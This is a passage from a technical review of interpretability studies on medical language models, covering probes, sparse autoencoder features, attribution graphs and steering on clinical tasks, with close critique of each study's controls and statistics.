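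The team also tested disease progression, writing nine sentences that ran from good health to death for each of four diseases: Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, COVID-19 and the lung disease COPD. The path traced by the hidden states often curved back, so that late stages lay closer to good health than some earlier stages did. In Parkinson's, stage 7 was the closest to the healthy stage at most layers, though the team left stage 2 out of this comparison.

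The wording of the sentences may partly explain this result. The healthy sentence and stage 7 ("Someone is unable to walk without assistance") both begin "Someone is", while stages 3 to 6 begin "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". Hidden states reflect grammar as well as meaning, so it would be worth repeating the test with several wordings of each stage before concluding that the model confuses severe illness with health.

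In another test, the team varied the dose of potassium chloride from the recommended 1,500 mg to a deadly 20,000 mg. The hidden states formed two groups, but these didn't match the doses at which the model predicted the patient would live or die, so a visible cluster need not determine the model's answer. The researchers say they don't understand the mismatch.

### Why MedGemma's clusters look poor

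MedGemma-27B is a version of Google's Gemma3-27B with further medical training, so its hidden states might be expected to group medical concepts well. They don't, as the silhouette scores at each model's best layer show:

| Model | Symptoms | Diseases | Drugs, by specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
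| Gemma3-27B | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

Medical training probably isn't the cause, because Gemma3-27B clusters just as poorly without it. In both models, the hidden states collapse into a few tight clumps in the middle layers and spread out again later. Marinescu and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the models may be wasting capacity in those middle layers.

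The measurement could be flawed. UMAP compared hidden states by the angle between them. If all of a model's hidden states point in nearly the same direction, the remaining differences in angle may be mostly noise. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. That model is far smaller than MedGemma-27B and the study was about emotions, so this is only weak evidence that MedGemma-27B has the same problem.

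There is better evidence that MedGemma's hidden states contain medical distinctions. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models, including MedGemma-27B, on hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, grouped by main diagnosis into 17 broad categories such as circulatory and respiratory disease. A linear probe separated the categories with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. In the Gemma family, the best sparse autoencoder feature reached 0.70 to 0.90 on its own.

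A probe can succeed where clustering fails because it can ignore most of the hidden state. Two heart drugs may differ in spelling, name length and side effects, which makes their hidden states less similar overall, but still share one property that a probe can find. The comparison isn't exact, because a discharge note gives a model far more context than a sentence of four or five words.

The notes also contain the names of diseases, so the objection to the drug-group probes partly applies here. Vaidyanathan's team checked this by giving the models only the name of a diagnosis. In the Qwen models, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten best features for each category were active, so most of the features don't activate on the name alone. They could still be responding to other telltale words, such as the names of drugs and tests.

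### Readable in one place, influential in another

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested whether these categories affect a model's output. They asked each model to choose the right category for a note, and added the hidden-state pattern for that category just before the model answered. This raised the probability of the right answer by 6.9 percentage points from 37.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base, and by 1.9 points from 49.6% in MedGemma-27B.

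The researchers used random patterns of the same strength as a control. After they subtracted the effect of these patterns, 4.4 points remained for Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.5 for MedGemma-27B, but nothing for MedGemma-4B or the chat version of Gemma-3-27B. The causal evidence is therefore good for the Qwen models and mixed for the Gemma family.

In the Qwen models, researchers could read the category with a probe or feature at almost any depth, but adding the pattern affected the answer most between about 60% and 85% of the way through the model. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the effect was more than ten times larger in this band than at other layers where the category was equally readable. The location of a diagnosis can therefore mean at least two things, the layers where a researcher can read it or the layers where changing it strongly affects the answer.

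An effect like this shows that the added pattern can influence the answer, but not that the model normally reaches its answer that way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a patch that changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive until the researchers intervened.

### Features from medical text

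Sparse autoencoders can also find narrower concepts than "circulatory disease". O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an autoencoder trained on all kinds of text uses its limited number of features for common patterns. They trained theirs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers instead, using hidden states from layer 20 of two small Gemma-2 models. These accounted for 15–20% more of the variation in those hidden states than general autoencoders did.

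A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers tested whether the label predicted which passages would activate the feature. The labels "infectious mononucleosis" and "femur in orthopedic injuries" both had an F1 score of 1.00. Features from a general autoencoder for the word "often" (0.98) and forms of "get" (0.99) scored almost as high, so a high score shows that a label fits its feature but not that the feature is medically useful.

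A feature that looks medical can mislead. For example, one of the new features, the "lapse feature", scored 0.97 and responded to both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. To a clinician, these conditions share little beyond part of their name and the idea of something slipping out of place.

In their main results, O'Neill and colleagues don't test whether changing a feature changes an answer. They mention successful steering experiments in their discussion, but leave tracing how features cause an answer to future work. Lamsiyah's review treats a label that predicts a feature's activity on unseen text as moderate evidence of what the feature means. Evidence of the feature's role in the model's calculations requires an intervention, ideally with checks for other explanations. For example, a feature for mononucleosis could be active whenever the disease comes up but have no effect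 on the treatment the model recommends.

### Jargon and medical fine-tuning

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested the model parts they identified. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models read a sentence from a health record and picked the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general-purpose model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other task, the models had to say whether a term was jargon. The general-purpose model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

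Because each layer adds to the hidden state, Keng and Sun could split a model's final score into contributions from individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) and feed-forward blocks. The parts that did best at choosing definitions were in layers 17 to 31, out of 32, and the top four were the same in both models. Switching off the top 20 parts reduced accuracy to 20%, which is chance, while switching off 20 random parts reduced it much less. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how strongly the model relies on existing parts, rather than where it handles definitions.

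This is causal evidence, but some of those 20 parts may only pick a letter from A to E. Removing them might make the model fail five-option tests on any subject. Removing the best parts harmed jargon recognition little more than removing random ones, so that ability seems to be more spread out across the model.

Keng and Sun's results point to late layers, while the drug-group study's results point to early layers in the same Llama model. Both can be right because the methods measure different things, and neither locates where the model stores medical knowledge. Patching the name of a drug group shows where the model still depends on the words of the question. Keng and Sun's method measures only direct contributions to the final score, so it assigns little importance to an early layer that supplies information for later ones to use.

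### A diagnosis traced inside Claude

The most detailed medical example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check for, Claude answered visual disturbances. Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

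The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features activated which others as the model reached its answer. Features for pregnancy contributed most to a group of features for preeclampsia, and features for blood pressure contributed second most. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active.

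To test the graph, the team suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. Claude's original answer therefore depended on the preeclampsia diagnosis. Claude had supplied that diagnosis itself, because the word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, so this result avoids the main problem with the drug-group probes.

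The other cases were less clear. In one, the patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The features for heart failure drew appropriately on the breathlessness and swelling. But the features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing the two diagnoses. They conclude that it uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

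*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a trace like the preeclampsia one can justify *local* trust, limited to this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Even that may be too much trust, since the suppression test covered only one textbook patient. Lindsey's team warns that the case is not a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### What a location can tell a clinician

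None of these methods checks whether an answer is true. In the patching formula, the researcher chooses which answer the patch should restore, and the calculation works equally well if that answer is false. If a model had learned only the old creatinine rule for metformin, a researcher might find a strong patching effect and a neat attribution graph for its outdated advice.

Hochman's team also used only facts that the models already recalled correctly, so their results can't show what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong. Researchers use truth probes to study the separate question of whether a model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers.

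Knowing where a calculation happens in a model is more useful to developers, who may want to know which layers to edit or retrain, than to doctors. A doctor usually wants to know something more practical, such as whether a patient's eGFR of 25 affected the model's advice to continue metformin, which should be stopped at that level. The doctor can test this without seeing any hidden states, by changing the 25 to 90 and asking again. If the advice stays the same, the model probably didn't use the number. Looking inside the model might show the layer at which the number stopped affecting the answer, but that wouldn't change the patient's treatment.

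## Reading correctness and evidence strength from hidden states

If a model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, a small program that reads them could warn a pharmacist about a wrong answer even when the model's wording and stated confidence look fine. Researchers usually use a linear probe for this. Many of these probes appear to work, but establishing what a successful probe has detected is much harder.

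### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher has a model's answers to 10,000 medical questions and has marked each one right or wrong. The researcher runs the model on each question, saves the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and one token (often the last), and fits this formula:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\mathbf{h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each of the several thousand numbers in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until wrong answers tend to get high probabilities, and leaves the language model unchanged. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and $b=-0.6$, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a 62% probability that the answer is wrong.

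A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by coincidence, so researchers need to test it on other examples. They usually split the data into three parts, train the probe on the first, use the second to choose the best layer, and report the score on the third. Choosing the layer on the test data would favour whichever layer scored well on it by chance.

A good test score shows that something in the hidden states predicts the label, but it could be anything that goes along with the label in that data. If most wrong answers concern rare diseases, a probe that detects rare diseases will look like a probe that detects errors. Four controls help to rule out such explanations:

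- *Shuffled labels.* The researcher assigns the labels at random and trains the probe again. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5.
- *A words-only classifier.* This learns from the same labels but sees only which words the text contains. Hidden states always reflect the words in the prompt, so a probe that does no better than this gives no evidence of anything deeper.
- *Held-out topics.* The researcher trains the probe on, say, heart disease and diabetes, and tests it on cancer.
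- *Held-out sources.* The researcher trains on one exam or database and tests on another, with a different writing style and different rules for assigning labels.

Shuffling the labels is the weakest of these controls because it rules out only coincidence, so a probe that detects just writing style would easily pass it.

### Truth or familiarity

The claim that models know more than they say goes back to early work on small models. Burns and colleagues (2022) fitted a probe to a model's last layer without telling it which statements were true, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe on labelled statements instead. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that true and false statements differ along a consistent direction in the hidden states. A researcher can estimate such a direction with simple subtraction:

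$$\mathbf{w}=\text{average }\mathbf{h}\text{ of true statements}-\text{average }\mathbf{h}\text{ of false statements}.$$

Later studies extended the claim from statements to a model's own answers. Gekhman, for example, found that a classifier could sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model never produced.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something familiar. They asked Llama-3-8B to complete 12,293 sentences based on Wikidata facts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and it completed 3,506 correctly. They then divided the errors into two groups according to how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token.

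If the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*. For example, a model may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the training text often mentions the two together. The other errors were *unassociated*, such as naming a plausible city for someone the model knows nothing about. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. This table shows how well three signals separated each group from correct answers, measured by AUROC:

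| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's page views detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, even though they contain no information about the model's hidden states. Most of the probe's success on these errors could therefore come from detecting whether the subject is well known.

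Associated errors overlap with correct answers partly by definition, because they are errors that depend on the subject, as correct answers do. But corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token also affected the two groups similarly, which is separate evidence that the model produces them in similar ways. The probe's 0.69 is still better than guessing, so the hidden states may contain some information about truth.

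If medical facts behave the same way, a probe could miss the errors that patients are most likely to see. A model that gives the old creatinine rule for metformin is recalling something it learned about a familiar drug, so the error is probably an associated one. In Cheang's data, associated errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects but 1% on the least popular. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness, because a model tends to repeat an error it has learned well.

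### Tests that give away the answer

Some tests of hallucination detectors put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) showed that a score based only on the words of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on one such test, HaluEval, and 0.71 on a medical one, MedHallu. A detector that uses hidden states did no better on HaluEval, with a reported AUROC of 0.98 (*MultiHaluDet*, 2026). One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods scored 1.0 on MedHallu, but they dismiss that result as an artefact of how the test was built.

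Two other tests used answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, two probes trained on labelled answers scored about 0.91, while methods that used no labels did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, which checks whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

But *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. The results most likely differ because of the amount of data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses and tested on 100, and one of their probes had 49,164 inputs. *Grounding Probes* tested on 2,700 responses.

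The two studies also used hidden states from different models. In *Grounding Probes*, a second model reads the response after the first has written it, and the probe uses the second model's hidden states. These can't contain any uncertainty that the first model left out of its response, so the probe must be using the text itself, perhaps by comparing it with the documents. This method could be useful for checking a clinical summary against a chart, but its results aren't evidence that the first model's hidden states encoded that the response was wrong.

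*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports stronger evidence for probes. In all 12 combinations of model and data set, a probe beat methods that compare repeated answers by at least 0.367. A nonlinear probe added at most 0.01, so a linear one seems to be enough. But the comparison may have put the repeated-answer methods at an unusual disadvantage, because none scored above 0.55, whereas semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in Farquhar's study. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's words-only score also reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA, one of the data sets used here.

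### Probes on medical exam questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model answers a medical question wrongly, which they count as hallucination. They tested three older medical models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, each on about 21,000 questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and two versions of PubMedQA. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

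The models' error rates varied widely between question sets. Meditron, for example, got 74% of MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising which set a question came from. The third column of this table estimates how well that would work by using each set's overall error rate as the score for every question in it.

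| Model | Probe, all questions | Question set alone | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which question set a question comes from predicts correctness almost as well as the probe does. Within a single exam, their probes do only slightly better than guessing. A hospital would probably use a detector on one kind of question at a time, so the last two columns better indicate how useful it would be.

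The result for Llama is more convincing. Its probe works within each exam and transfers between them, scoring 0.76 when trained on MedMCQA and tested on MedQA, and 0.82 the other way round. The probe also beats Llama's token probability, which scored 0.76 on all the questions together. But probes trained on either version of PubMedQA scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on the two exams.

Even this probe would raise many false alarms. Llama got about 208 of every 1,000 questions wrong. To catch 80% of those errors, the probe would have to flag about 353 answers, of which 187 would be correct.

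The signal doesn't seem to depend on a few specific neurons. A probe that used a random 500 of the 14,336 neurons in Llama's best layer scored 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. The best probes used activity from around the start of a model's answer, so they may be detecting that a question is hard rather than that a particular answer is false. A warning about hard questions could still help a pharmacist decide what to check.

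### The strength of clinical evidence

A claim can be true and still rest on weak evidence, and a doctor needs to know when it does. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether hidden states contain information about how strong the evidence for a claim is, and whether models can state it. The study collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and assigned 20,611 of them an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. It tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general-purpose, medical and reasoning models.

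For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a four-way probe on 14,425 graded claims, used 3,093 to choose the layer and tested it on another 3,093. The probe gives each grade $k$ a probability $p_k$, which the study also combines into a single score:

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{4}k\,p_k.$$

If "very low" counts as 1 and "high" as 4, a claim with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% scores 2.2. The study then asked each model to state the grade directly, first without examples and then with eight. Some models gave no usable answers, so the figures for stated grades cover 16 models without examples and 15 with eight.

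| Median result | Probe | Grade stated without examples | Grade stated with eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the assigned grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they don't express. The gap in accuracy is large, but a program that always answered "low" would score slightly more than 47%. It would score 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The correlation and the AUROC are better evidence, because that program would get no credit on either.

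The study's main strength is that it ran all four controls and reported the results plainly:

| Test | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, ordinary test set | 0.718 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.448 |
| Words-only classifier | 0.789 |
| Probe within a single source | 0.599 |
| Probe on held-out topics | 0.580 |
| Probe on a held-out grading framework | 0.520 |

The words-only classifier beat the typical probe, and adding the hidden states made it worse for all 22 models. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from vocabulary. The probe beat a classifier based on length, cautious wording and rare words by 0.113, so those three features don't fully explain the signal. But the results can be explained without assuming that the models understood how strong the evidence was.

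The results by model size support this interpretation. Probes scored highest on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.757), compared with 0.704 on Qwen3-14B, and scored lowest on the reasoning models as a group. If the probes were measuring medical understanding, they should have scored higher on larger models.

The probe's performance on held-out topics ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.0 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics where the grade coincided with the source of the claims, so the probe could succeed by identifying the source. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two grading frameworks and tested it on the third, it did no better than guessing.

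### Labels that a model could hardly state

The source of the grades is another problem for the comparison with stated grades. Trialstreamer, a database that automatically processes clinical trial reports, supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims (96%). Its software estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. From these estimates, the study graded the best quarter of the trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

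The label therefore depends on how a trial ranks against the others in the database, but the model is given only a sentence about what the trial found. For example, one sentence labelled "very low" reports that polished surfaces were rougher than glazed ones, but not significantly. An expert couldn't tell from that sentence which quarter the trial belonged to. The prompt also offered "high" as an option, although no Trialstreamer claim could be graded that way.

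The probe learned these conventions from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models had at most eight. A stated accuracy of 22% may be partly due to the models not knowing an unusual marking scheme. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or light fine-tuning could narrow the gap.

The "high" grade has a different problem. Of its 513 claims, 395 describe medical practices that a later trial overturned. These texts have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer texts, and the full example in the paper contains the words "a reversal". A probe could easily recognise them by their length or wording, without detecting evidence strength. The AUROC gives all four grades equal weight, although only 77 test claims were "high". If the probe ranked those almost perfectly, its average AUROC for the other three grades would be about 0.63, close to the 0.599 it achieved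 within a single source.

The study labels these 395 texts false because they are meant to state the overturned belief. But the example correctly reports that lockable pesticide boxes failed to reduce poisonings, so at least some of the labels look wrong.

Tayebi Arasteh also reports that evidence strength and truth are separate signals, because the direction for one did not predict the other. This result came from a special set of claims in which the probe identified the evidence grade almost perfectly (0.999). Grade and source were closely linked in that set, so the "grade" direction may have represented source or writing style instead.

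One part of that analysis is a good test of truth probes because it uses matched claims that differ only in the direction of the effect, such as that vitamin A significantly *increases* serum iron compared with placebo and that it significantly *decreases* it. A probe therefore can't rely on style. The median AUROC for telling true claims from false ones was only 0.585, on a small sample. The models may not have stored these trial results, in which case their hidden states would contain little information about which claims were true.

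The study suggests using a probe to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. Such a probe had a median AUROC of 0.692 and a median accuracy of 70.6%. But 72.9% of the test claims counted as weak, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. A simple text classifier did about as well, and it would work with commercial models whose hidden states a hospital can't see.

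### A trained probe against an untrained prompt

Unequal training also affects studies of medical images. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) asked models that process images and text to answer multiple-choice questions about scans and pathology slides, then trained a probe to pick the answer from the same models' hidden states. On PathVQA, a set of yes-or-no pathology questions, Gemma-4B answered 57.0% correctly when prompted, while the probe reached 86.4%. The researchers conclude that the models contain much more of the answer than they express.

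The probe had up to 1,000 labelled examples from the same data set, though, and the prompted model had none. A probe can learn from such examples which answers are common for each kind of question, without using the image. To check for this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues retrained the probe with blank images for two of the models. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the blank-image probe for Llama-3.2-11B scored 68.4%, about the same as the 68.1% the prompted model scored with the real images.

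The real images raised that probe's score to 76.0%, so the hidden states it read contained useful information from the images. But the team reports the blank-image test only for VQA-RAD and SLAKE, another set of medical image questions, and not for PathVQA, where the probes' advantage was largest.

Testing a probe on a different data set removes its practice on that set. These are the results for InternVL3-1B, a small general-purpose model:

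| Method | PathVQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 62.8% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Probe trained on the same set | 82.2% | 83.1% | 72.6% |
| Best probe trained on a different set | 63.0% | 75.2% | 61.6% |

The probe's advantage disappears in the last row, even though that row uses the best-performing of the other training sets. The 19-point gap on PathVQA therefore doesn't measure knowledge that the model fails to express. The hidden states may still contain the answers, because a probe can fail to transfer for other reasons, such as a different style of question.

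A fairer comparison gives the model labelled examples too. Nourbakhsh's team fine-tuned two models on each data set's full training set, then trained probes on 1,000 of the same examples. When prompted, the fine-tuned models matched the probes on PathVQA. The probes still scored higher on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%). Most of the study's models scored above 59.5% on VQA-RAD without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning on that data set may have gone badly.

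The best evidence of unexpressed knowledge in the study comes from a method that needs no labels. It takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than the answer the model writes. Across three models and three data sets, this raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, while trained probes reached 78.6%. Models do lose some correct answers when writing their responses, but this accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between prompting and probing.

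## Using a model's internals to correct clinical errors

A probe can flag a doubtful answer, but a person still has to correct it. Researchers have tried to automate the correction by changing the model. They either steer it by altering its hidden states while it generates a reply, or edit its weights so that it gives a different answer from then on.

### Four interventions on a triage task

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to make a model catch hazards it had missed. They used 400 short cases, of which three physicians labelled 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a drug unsafe for the patient's kidneys. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only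 12 contained a hazard.

Basu and colleagues tested two models of about 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Qwen 2.5 7B is a general-purpose model from 2024. Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen flagged 65 (45%). But a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers concluded that Qwen encoded nearly all the knowledge it needed but failed to use it in its answers.

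For concept steering, they set 20 hazard-related concepts in Steerling to chosen values. For sparse-autoencoder steering, they held 20 hazard-related features in Qwen at the average level seen in hazards it had caught. The other two methods, which they call activation patching and a truthfulness separator vector, use the same formula at neighbouring layers:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{caught}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{caught}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

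The vector $\mathbf{v}$ points from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for caught ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Unlike patching as it is normally done, neither method copies a hidden state from another run.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
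| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| "Patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| "Patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

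The concept-steering rows cover only the doctor-written cases. Oddly, the best setting switched hazard concepts off, and chance may explain most of the changes. Steerling caught 36% of these hazards at baseline. If each reply had a 36% chance of flagging a hazard whatever the case said, running the model again would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% and lost 62%. Steerling also flagged 30% of the benign cases, so it could barely tell hazardous cases from benign ones even before steering. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether concept steering would help a more capable model.

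The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are suspicious too. The method replaces a hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of it, which should alter at least a few replies, even when the chosen features are random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a fault in the setup could explain the result equally well. The autoencoder also wasn't very sparse, averaging 1,455 active features per token.

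The steering vector did best. At strength 10, it would raise Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (56%). The random vector made results worse at strength 5, so the direction seems to matter. But the researchers calculated the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, and they don't describe a test on new cases. They also don't report how often the steered model flagged benign cases, so it could have caught more hazards simply by flagging more cases overall.

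### Does the model know more than it does?

The claimed gap of 53 percentage points is between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and Qwen's detection rate of 45.1%. Much of it comes from how the two were measured.

A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor" to decide whether it had flagged a hazard. The prompt asked the model to advise a care coordinator and gave "contact doctor" as an example of an action, but the published list of phrases includes neither that nor "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which would be natural wording for a coordinator. Twenty-one of the hazards concern privacy, and a reply could handle those properly without sending anyone to a doctor.

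With a better parser, Qwen's detection rate rises to 73%, or 105 of 144 hazards. That is 40 more detections than with the original parser, while the best steering vector added 15. If the better parser kept the original detections, Qwen had detected about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed, and the vector may partly capture a difference in wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the parser's faults affect steered and unsteered replies equally, but that isn't true if steering makes the model more likely to use a phrase on the parser's list.

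The gap is also between two different measures, since AUROC covers every cut-off and a detection rate covers only one. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and Qwen classified 70% correctly with the original parser.

That still leaves a large difference, but the probe had labelled examples to learn from, and the two sources of cases gave it an easy clue. Most hazards are in the doctor's cases and most benign cases are real messages. Suppose a classifier ignores the medicine and gives every doctor-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. With only two scores, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

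$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{source only}}=\frac12\left(\frac{132}{144}+\frac{188}{256}\right)=\frac{0.917+0.734}{2}\approx 0.83.$$

The same classifier would get 80% of the cases right, more than Qwen did. The 80% figure is calculated from the study's case counts and isn't one of its reported results.

Where the cases came from can't fully explain the probe's score, though. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe wrongly ordered about 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case. In 8,976 of those pairs, doctors wrote both cases. Even if all the errors were among these, the probe would have ranked 92% of these pairs correctly. The same reasoning guarantees only about 70% for pairs of real messages, the kind a working triage system would have to read.

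The probe may have relied on the cases' vocabulary. It already scored 0.96 at layer 0, where Qwen has barely begun to process the text. The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, so at that depth the probe's input contained little information beyond which words appeared in the case. They don't report a words-only classifier, which might have scored just as well. I think the result shows that the cases contain clear signs of hazard, not that Qwen recognised the hazards and then failed to mention them.

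One way to test that claim is to ask the model for a probability and compare it with the model's decision. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) did this with the cases from the disputed ChatGPT Health test. ChatGPT Health, reportedly based on GPT-5-mini, had caught only 48% of the emergencies, but the probabilities that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 gave had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Both results are based on just four emergencies. With a broader definition of an emergency, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

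Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to a trade-off that nobody had specified. If missing an emergency is $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer a patient whenever the probability $p$ of an emergency satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With $r=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $r=5$ it is 17%. When the researchers stated a ratio of 5 or 10 in the prompt, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Stating the ratio requires no access to hidden states. It may not work for a model like Qwen 2.5 7B, because GPT-5-mini hardly responded to the ratios with its reasoning turned off. A cautious threshold also can't fully explain Qwen's misses, since Qwen flagged 16% of the benign cases too.

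Larger models also show a gap between reasoning and action, but it looks much smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their final decisions on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. A small gap doesn't always mean good decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to some action more readily, often the wrong one.

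### Changing a patient's gender or race

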